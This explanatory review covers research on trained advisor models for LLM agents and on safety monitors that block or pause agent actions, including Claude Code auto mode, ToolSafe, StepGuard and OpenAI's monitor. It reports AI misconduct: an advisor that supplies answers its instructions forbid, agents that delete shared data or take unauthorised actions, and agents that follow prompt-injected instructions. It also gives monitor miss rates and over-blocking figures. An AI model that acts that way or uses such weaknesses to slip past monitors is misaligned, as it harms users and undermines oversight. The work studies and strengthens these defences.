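Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, describe Caddie, which gives credit more precisely by testing one message at a time:

1. The agent works alone up to a randomly chosen step.
2. The advisor reads that prefix and writes 16 different messages.
3. From 16 copies of the prefix, each with one of the messages added, the agent continues to the end.
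4. Each message earns the result of its own continuation, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training scores it against the other 15 as in GRPO.

This method uses the shared-prefix design described earlier to train an advisor. The researchers ran each message once because running it five times, which would reduce chance variation, led to similar final performance in a trial. If all 16 continuations succeed or all fail, the group carries no information and the training program discards it.

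This procedure compares messages only with each other, so it teaches the advisor what to write but not whether to write. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting the average result of continuations without any message, so that the score estimated the advantage of intervening. That version improved early and later fell behind. One explanation they offer is that once most messages lead to better results than no message, even the weaker ones get a positive score. The trial used 20 tasks and has no error margins, so it does not establish which score is better.

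The advisor and the agent both ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. They were tested on ALFWorld and MuSiQue. Each MuSiQue question requires combining two to four facts, which the agent had to find either in 20 supplied passages or on Wikipedia.

| Advisor | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
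| Untrained Kimi K3, a much stronger model | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

Training the advisor roughly doubled the success rate on ALFWorld and in the tests with supplied passages, compared with using the same advisor untrained. On Wikipedia, the trained advisor's lead over Kimi K3 is small enough to be due to chance. Training took about 2,000 steps for MuSiQue and 800 for ALFWorld on eight high-end graphics processors. It also requires an environment that the developer can copy, as do other uses of a shared prefix.

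### Who decides when to ask

Polezhaev and colleagues define three rules for calling the advisor. Under the windowed rule, the system calls it once, at a random step within a fixed range, which can be a single step. Under the probabilistic rule, the system calls it at each step with a fixed probability. Under the tool-call rule, the agent asks for advice with a tool call. They trained with the windowed rule and ran the main tests with the tool-call rule, allowing up to three requests.

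They compare the agent's requests only with calls at a fixed step and publish no results for random calls. They give four examples, chosen because the fixed step did better, in which it beat the agent's own timing by about one to seven points. Timing mattered a great deal. Qwen3-4B answered 17.8% of the questions when it received its one message at step 3, and 30.9% when it received it at step 4. The best step differed between agents, which is a good reason to let the agent ask. But in two of the examples, Qwen3.8-27B solved 19.1% and 20.9% of the Wikipedia questions when it chose when to ask. It solved 26.7% without an advisor in the main test, so asking for advice may have lowered its score.

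Agents also differ in how readily they ask for advice. Asawa and colleagues tried the same arrangement and found that frontier models hardly ever called the advisor. Caddie instructs its agents to treat the advisor as a very important tool and to consider calling it at least once, which may explain why they called it.

### Learning when to say nothing

*ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lets the advisor decide when to give advice. Before each of the agent's responses, the advisor either writes advice or outputs a code meaning "no advice". The agent sees the advice only while writing that response, because the system keeps it out of the permanent transcript.

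The training combines rewards for whole runs with corrections to individual decisions:

1. GRPO scores every output of the advisor, silences included, by the result of the run.
2. For runs that fell short, another model reads the full record and flags up to five decisions, with a correction for each.
3. The system keeps a correction if the original advice seems to have mattered, or if the advisor had stayed silent.
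4. A copy of the advisor reads the correction. Training then moves the advisor's word probabilities closer to the copy's, while the advisor sees only what it knew at the time.

To judge whether advice mattered, the advisor predicts the agent's recorded response twice, once with the advice in view and once without. The score c is the average, over the T words of the response, of

ln P(word | with advice) − ln P(word | without advice)

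If c is close to zero, the advice made almost no difference to the prediction, and correcting it would probably teach little. The system keeps the correction only if the absolute value of c exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it repeats the calculation with advice from unrelated tasks and chooses a value that at most about 5% of those messages would exceed. This needs no further runs of the agent, but it measures how the advice affects the advisor's prediction, not the agent's behaviour.

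A simplified mathematical model shows why learning from every correction can limit how good an advisor becomes. In the model, advice makes no difference in half of all situations. In the rest, good advice succeeds 90% of the time and bad advice 10%. After a failure that advice could have prevented, the correction favours the good advice by 80 to 20, and after any other failure it is neutral. As the advisor improves, preventable failures become rarer, so more of the corrections are neutral and push it back towards giving good and bad advice equally often. An advisor that learns from all corrections ends up giving the good advice 65% of the time, while one that keeps only a quarter of the neutral corrections reaches 73%. The model does not prove that c picks out the right corrections.

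The main test suggests that the selection works. It used Qwen3-8B as the advisor's model and took its tasks from BFCL-v3, which requires tool calls over several turns of conversation. Each result from training is an average of three training runs.

| Advisor | Agent on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| The agent's own model, untrained | 59.2% | 60.4% |
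| Trained on run results only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Trained with all corrections added | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Trained with randomly chosen corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The random version kept as many corrections as the AdviSD rule would have kept in the same runs, so the difference of 2.5 to 4.9 points comes from which corrections the advisor learned. Only the selection of corrections was random, and the agent never received random advice. On EnvScaler, another set of tool-use tasks, the average score with the Gemini agent rose from 75.7 to 84.8.

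The advisor stayed silent more often as it trained. In one training run with the Claude agent, it gave no advice before 24% of responses during the first 20 updates and before 44% during the last 100. The prompted teachers in Int-Bench, by contrast, intervened almost every time. Agrawal and colleagues did not test a version that always had to give advice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from staying silent.

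In one task, a user asked the agent to book a flight and said any travel class within the budget was fine. Without the advisor, the agent asked which class the user wanted and never booked the flight. When the advisor recommended economy, the agent booked it. The advisor gave advice before six of the 13 responses in the advised run. The researchers picked this example from 16 tasks. The agent succeeded on 13 of them both with and without the advisor, on two only with it, and on one only without it.

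Each BFCL training run took 200 updates, with 64 agent runs per update, for a total of 12,800 runs of a commercial model. Training also required calls to the model that wrote the corrections. In use, the advisor adds a call to an eight-billion-parameter model before every response.

### Learning from the agent's failures

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, avoids reinforcement learning altogether. The method finds out by trial what would have helped and trains the advisor to write it:

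1. Run the agent on training tasks with known answers, have a strong model describe each failure, and group the descriptions into a fixed list of remedies and three to eight general strategies.
2. Run every task again under each strategy and record which one scored best. If none beats the agent's normal approach, the label is to change nothing.
3. Let a teacher model, which sees the correct answer and all the runs, write the advice that would have helped, choosing from the fixed lists.
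4. Train a small advisor to write the same advice from the task alone.

The measure of success is the average of R(with advice) − R(without advice) over new tasks, where R is the score from 0 to 1. The second step takes the most compute, between four and nine runs per training task, but it happens only once.

This advisor writes its advice before the run starts, so it cannot react to anything the agent does. It can only anticipate mistakes that the agent tends to make on tasks of that kind. For example, if a company publishes each product category's share of sales but not the dollar amounts, a financial research agent that does not know this may fill a table with its own estimates.

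Koyluoglu, who works for Samaya, tested an eight-billion-parameter advisor on the company's own research agent. On FrontierFinance, a set of 220 financial research questions, advice raised the agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. Without advice, the agent scored 56.0% on its high-effort setting. The advised agent's 0.6-point lead over that setting is probably too small to mean much, but it cost 37% less per question. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, advice raised a small agent's rate of successful purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%. Part of that gain came from listing the size and colour the user had requested as buttons to click. The agent already had this information but tended to overlook it.

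### What else could explain the gains

In the first three studies, untrained advisors often lowered the scores, much as prompted warnings did in the tests of Vasudev and colleagues. This rules out the explanation that any second model would have helped. In Caddie and AdviSD, the untrained advisor also had the same access to the agent as the trained one.

None of those three studies deliberately sent the agent useless messages. In the closest test, Asawa and colleagues took an advisor trained to suggest the length of reviews and had it advise GPT-5 mini on mathematics, translation and coding. The scores were essentially the same as without an advisor, which suggests that irrelevant advice neither helps nor hurts that agent much.

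The unadvised agent also did not get the advisor's share of computation to spend on further attempts. The high-effort setting in the finance test is the closest to this control, and advice there achieved about as much as extra effort at a lower cost. The other gains might be smaller when compared with an agent that could try twice.

If a developer can retrain the agent, doing so may help more than training an advisor. On the translation task, a small Qwen agent scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a trained advisor and 42.4 after direct training. An advisor can also improve an agent that has already been trained directly. After Polezhaev and colleagues trained their agent on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, it solved 49.7% of the questions with supplied passages, and a new advisor trained with that agent raised this to 63.6%.

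### Weak advisors and strong agents

Small advisors improved the results of much larger models. Polezhaev and colleagues trained an advisor with Qwen3-4B as the agent, then attached it to other agents. The table shows the results on MuSiQue with supplied passages.

| Agent | No advisor | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Untrained Kimi K3 | Trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 36.0% | 41.6% |
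| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3 did worse when it advised itself and better when a much smaller trained model advised it. A generally capable model is therefore not necessarily a good advisor, and a less capable one can still give useful advice. The gains were smaller with Wikipedia searches, at 0.8 points for two of the agents and 6.2 points for Kimi K3.

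In every study, the training tasks came with a scorer that already had the criteria for success, and the advisor learned what tended to raise the score. These results therefore do not show that a weak model can judge work it could not do itself. The clearest example is a test in which named users wanted reviews of different lengths, such as ten words for one user and a thousand for another. GPT-5 could presumably write a better review than the seven-billion-parameter advisor, but it had no information about these preferences, which the advisor had learned from the rewards. On a standard set of mathematics problems, where the agent was not missing any such information, a trained advisor brought no significant gain.

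Scalable oversight is hardest where no such scorer exists. Engels's estimates concern these problems, where the overseer has to recognise a flaw that a stronger model may have hidden. None of the four studies measured how often an advisor spotted errors, and an advisor that can't spot them can still raise the success rate.

An advisor may also learn to solve the task itself instead of giving advice. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained an advisor on mathematics, within a few hundred training steps it began supplying solutions for the agent to follow. The reward favours this because no advice can score higher than a correct solution that the agent always copies. But the pair can then do no better than the advisor alone. The researchers recommend their method for tasks in which the agent must gather more information. Even in those tasks, the advisor sometimes gave the answer. In one search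 task, it told the agent the exact title to submit, although its instructions forbade it to answer the question.

If breaking a rule raises the score and the scorer misses the violation, training may even reward the advisor for recommending it. A developer who wants the advisor to prevent harm has to penalize that harm in the reward or use a separate monitor for it.

### When the agent changes

Advice becomes less useful if the agent no longer makes the mistakes the advisor learned to correct. Polezhaev and colleagues trained an advisor that raised the original agent's success rate by 25.3 points with supplied passages. After they trained the agent, the same advisor added only 2.0 points, while one trained with the improved agent added 13.9. The new advisor had no such advantage with Wikipedia searches, where it added 3.7 points and the old one added 4.8, but it had trained only on supplied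 passages.

A stronger agent may also benefit less because it already has the skills that the advisor's advice would supply. The translation advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6. On taxes, however, GPT-5.2 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini (18.4 points versus 12.0), so the newer model still lacked something that the advisor had learned.

Advice can even become harmful when the new agent has different habits. On DeepDive, a set of hard web-search questions, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from suggestions to search further. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most from being told to answer. One version of the Caddie advisor lowered the larger agent's success rate on these questions from 48.8% to 44.5%, and another left it about the same.

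AdviSD's advisors still helped somewhat when the researchers swapped them between the Gemini and Claude agents, but each did worse than the advisor trained for that agent. The advisors also gave better results than the alternatives tested when attached to other versions of the same models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those versions are older than the ones used in training, so this did not test the usual case, in which a deployed agent moves to a newer version.

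Developers can keep advice current by training the advisor and the agent together. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), cited by Polezhaev and colleagues, describes a method called ECHO that does this so that the feedback adapts as the agent learns. The approach requires control over the agent's training. Anyone who advises a commercial model has to repeat the pilot after each update and retrain the advisor if the gain has disappeared.

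## Blocking a harmful action and letting the agent continue

A monitor that guards against harm has to stop dangerous actions without blocking legitimate work. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The effect on the user also depends on what happens after a block. If a block ends the run, a single false positive prevents the agent from finishing the task. With block-and-continue, the monitor blocks only that action and sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try another approach.

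Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way in its auto mode. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs commands or edits files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic argues that people who see too many prompts stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

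### What auto mode checks

Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch agents that go further than the user intended or misjudge how much an action will affect. In one example based on the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

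Most actions never reach the classifier:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

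The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous, and the tools' outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

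Like the judge in *ORBIT*, this classifier often has enough information to refuse a dangerous action but too little to suggest a better one. The agent has the missing information, which is a good reason to hand the task back to it with an explanation.

The classifier compares each action with more than 20 default rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company and weakening security. It then looks for exceptions and for signs that the user authorised the action. Its instructions are strict about authorisation, so a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission to change anything. Users can adjust the rules and list the systems they trust.

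### Two stages

The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Because most actions pass the first stage, the slower second stage rarely runs.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

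| | Real calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks from about 850 to about 40. Misses rose, however, because the second stage wrongly cleared some harmful actions that the first stage had flagged and could not catch any that the first stage had let through.

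The 17% false negative rate is less certain because it is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, and the classifier might do better or worse on actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

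### Why one block should not end the run

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long run gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If each check has a probability f of blocking a harmless action and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false block in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

When f is 0.004, this is 18% for 50 checks, 55% for 200 and 87% for 500. If the first stage decided alone, f would be 0.085, and this would be 59% after only ten checks.

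False blocks probably cluster, because a task with one action the classifier misjudges is likely to contain others like it. If so, fewer runs would have a false block than the formula predicts, but those runs would have more of them. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 calls included ones that normally skip the classifier. If they did, the false-block rate per checked action is higher than 0.4%.

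Most blocks may be wrong even though the classifier is usually right. Suppose one in every 1,000 checked actions is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. If every block ended the run, five out of six stopped runs might have been harmless, and the monitor's disruption rate would be high. If the agent can continue, each false block typically causes one retry.

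In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds an alternative after a false block, but gives no figure.

Letting the agent continue also gives it more opportunities to do harm, so auto mode sets limits. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and escalates to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Isolated false alarms will almost never trigger either limit, because 200 checks produce less than one false block on average. When a run reaches a limit, it is probably because the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the classifier keeps misjudging the same kind of action, and a person can find out which.

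### Auto mode against human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval in an experiment and in an analysis of real sessions. All the figures come from Anthropic, which develops and sells the product.

For the experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. The published totals imply these results:

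| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the planted commands (13.6%) and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Adding a human check to auto mode would have helped little, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

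The difference is too large to be due to chance, but it might be smaller among developers working on their own projects, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A monitor also has to let harmless commands through, and Anthropic does not report how many of those the testers or auto mode blocked during the study. A monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the estimate for auto mode is less precise than you would expect from the number of testers.

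The analysis of real sessions is observational and covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

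Auto mode may have caused some of that difference, but users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Flagging could also distort the comparison, because if a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, the auto mode group will contain more sessions in which nothing harmful happened. Anthropic gives no session counts, so the margin of error is unknown. Self-selection also affects its productivity figure, which is that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans proposed about 25% more code changes.

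Both comparisons use human approval as the baseline, so they do not measure how much harm auto mode prevents compared with having no monitor. That matters because 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who skip approval, but arguably a step back for anyone who checks every action carefully. A pass-through control, in which the classifier runs but blocks nothing, would show how many dangerous actions the agent carries out when nobody intervenes.

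One of Anthropic's tests did include a version without the monitor, and the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the monitor had little to prevent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, planted malicious instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode or manual approval, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced every attack.

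Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave the classifier a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The published results do not include false positive rates before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the updated classifier also blocked more legitimate work.

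### Ending the run or returning feedback

Anthropic has not published a comparison between block-and-continue and ending the run. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested both with the same guard, a seven-billion-parameter model that reads the transcript and judges each tool call before it runs. When the guard found a problem, one version ended the run, while the other gave the agent the guard's analysis and let it choose a new action.

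The experiments used AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks, such as banking and travel booking, in which the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

| Agent | Response to unsafe actions | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | End the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
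| GPT-4o | Return feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the run | 1.1% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Return feedback | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Ending the run and blocking the action with feedback both stopped nearly all the attacks, but GPT-4o completed twice as many user tasks with feedback as when the run was ended, and far more than it did without a guard. An unguarded agent that follows the attacker's instructions often neglects the user's task, so blocking the attacker's action can return it to that task. Qwen2.5-14B gave in to fewer attacks without a guard, and feedback did not raise the number of tasks it completed above the unguarded level, but it avoided the drop caused by ending the run.

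The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended the run also had a separate filter for suspicious input, which may have stopped more runs. The size of the benefit depended on the kind of attack. On another benchmark, when the attacker's instructions were part of the user's request, GPT-4o completed 18.9% of tasks with feedback and 2.8% when the system ended the run. When the instructions were in a tool's output, it completed 49.0% with feedback and 46.6% when the system ended the run.

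Letting the agent continue has no benefit when the user's request is itself malicious, because there is no legitimate work to save. In tests with harmful requests, GPT-4o refused 96.6% when the system ended the run and 94.3% when it returned feedback. The extra chances to continue made the agent slightly less safe.

Feedback makes the transcript longer, but it can also reduce the number of steps the agent takes. With GPT-4o, the guard sent feedback about once per AgentDojo task. The agent's input grew by 36%, but the average number of steps fell from 6.4 to 3.8, probably because the agent spent less effort on the attackers' goals.

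### Guards that block too much or too little

In these tests, feedback worked well because the guard recognised most of the attacks. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which the user's request is harmless and nobody is attacking the agent, but the easiest way to finish the task does damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. An agent that deletes the whole history completes the request but destroys data the user wanted to keep.

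The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 45 such tasks with and without a guard running on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. When the guard blocked an action, it explained why, and the agent could try again. If the guard also rejected two revised actions, the run ended.

| Result | No guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Ended after repeated blocks | – | 2 |

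The guard corrected one unsafe run, halted another, and halted one run that had succeeded safely without it. With so few changes, chance could explain the difference. The guard was right 79.9% of the time on a separate test of single actions, but only half the time on actions taken from tasks like these. In most of the unsafe runs, the guard did not stop the damage, so feedback could not help.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard with four billion parameters and attached it to an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the guard blocks an action, the agent receives a message that asks it to reflect but doesn't include the guard's reasons. *StepGuard* tested this setup on AgentDojo, on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, and on AgentHarm, which mixes harmful and legitimate requests.

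| Benchmark | Measure of harm, without and with the guard | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% to 1.2% of attacks succeeded | 89.7% to 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% to 9.3% of attacks succeeded | 73.3% to 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | Harm score fell from 22.8 to 3.4 | 70.9% to 52.8% |

On AgentDojo, the guard stopped most attacks without hurting the agent's performance on the user's tasks. On AgentHarm, it prevented a lot of harm, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell by 18 percentage points. Another guard reduced the harm score to 1.3, but the agent completed only 18.7% of the legitimate tasks. Letting an agent continue after a block helps little if the guard also blocks the other ways of doing the task.

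Zheng and colleagues examined 307 false alarms from separate tests on recorded actions. In 43.6% of them, the guard flagged a legitimate use of a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments. In another 25.7%, it reacted to suspicious content that the agent had already handled safely. In a further 20.8%, it flagged clumsy or inefficient work as dangerous.

Some of this over-blocking came from how the guard was trained. The researchers changed its training to give more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, it was judging less accurately. With standard training, the agent completed 85.3% of the legitimate tasks on AgentDojo and 60.0% on AgentDyn. The new method raised these rates by about five and seven points respectively, while raising the success rate of attacks by only 0.3 points on each benchmark. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version that ended the run, so their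 results show what a better guard can achieve but not how much the agent gained from continuing.

### Does the agent need to know the reason?

The guard in StepGuard doesn't give the agent its reasons, whereas those in auto mode and ToolSafe do. Mou and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons with Qwen2.5-14B by replacing the guard's full analysis with its safety rating alone. Without a guard, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 86.5% of the time, and the agent completed 52.3% of the user's tasks. With only the rating, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time and the agent completed 52.5% of tasks. With the full analysis, the figures were 7.0% and 58.1%. The analysis was also much longer than the rating, so its length could explain part of the effect.

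Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) ran a closer comparison in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*. They studied agents that invent details the user never gave. For example, if a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, the agent may make one up when it should ask. Their monitor is a small addition to the agent's model. It uses the model's internal signals to detect an invented detail and name it before the tool call runs.

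In the generic condition, the agent received a message saying only that the system had blocked its call because of a hallucination. In the specific condition, the message also identified the invented detail, such as the date. The same detector triggered both messages, and they were similar in form and length, so the generic one is close to a placebo. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B and attempted 500 tasks with a simulated user who revealed information gradually.

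| Measure | No blocking | Generic message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Correct calls blocked by mistake | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Blocked runs in which the agent recovered | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Details in executed calls that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required details that the agent supplied | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |

The specific message clearly helped agents recover from a block. Its effect on overall success is uncertain, because its 1.8-point lead over the generic message is about as large as the margin of error on each figure. Both kinds of blocking made the executed calls more accurate, but with the generic message the agent supplied fewer of the details the task required. The specific message avoided nearly all of that loss.

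The false block rate fell by two-thirds with the same detector, probably because the message changed what the agent did next. After a generic block, the agent often guessed again, either inventing a new value for the same detail or changing a different one, and these attempts gave the detector more difficult calls to judge. A monitor's error rate in use therefore depends partly on the feedback it gives the agent, which a test on recorded actions will not show.

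The results were much weaker on 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools. About 2% of runs succeeded whether the system sent a specific message, a generic one or none. With the specific message, the detector blocked fewer correct calls (13.2%, compared with 15.9% for the generic message) and agents recovered from more blocks (29.3%, compared with 20.0%), but both differences could be due to chance. The detector still distinguished invented details from real ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.966 on familiar tools), but the small agent almost always failed these tasks even when told what was wrong. Blocking did make the agent's executed calls more accurate, so it offered some protection.

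### Pausing for the user

Some monitors let a person decide whether the agent should continue, instead of letting the agent try again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had paused access to the model after it took actions that users had not authorised. The new monitor reads the whole transcript, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to an unacceptable result. If it finds signs that the model is ignoring a user's restriction or a safety limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

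OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays are an imperfect test because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rates, but says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

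A pause only helps if the user examines the session properly, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. People may pay more attention to rarer and larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. The two rates are only loosely comparable, since users may reject a plan because they want something different and not because they see a danger in it.

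Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tries to keep interruptions to the user rare. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier that can read project files, such as a script that a command would run, before it decides whether to block an action. When it blocks one, it gives the agent the reason and the first chance to respond, and the agent can often continue without involving the user.

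The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption of the user. The 4% includes correct blocks, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate. Cursor does not publish the number of reviewed actions per chat, but if each chat had ten and the blocks were independent, about a third of chats would contain a block. A 7% interruption rate would then mean that in most of those chats the agent found another way or gave up the action without asking the user.

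Cursor's developers also run the same test case several times to check the classifier's consistency. They take a split result, such as six allows and four blocks, as a sign that its instructions are unclear. Their test set includes 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of their own coding sessions, plus synthetic cases, which they added because serious dangers are rare in ordinary work. They have not published the classifier's error rates on either group, so the low interruption rate shows that it seldom bothers users, but not how much harm it prevents.
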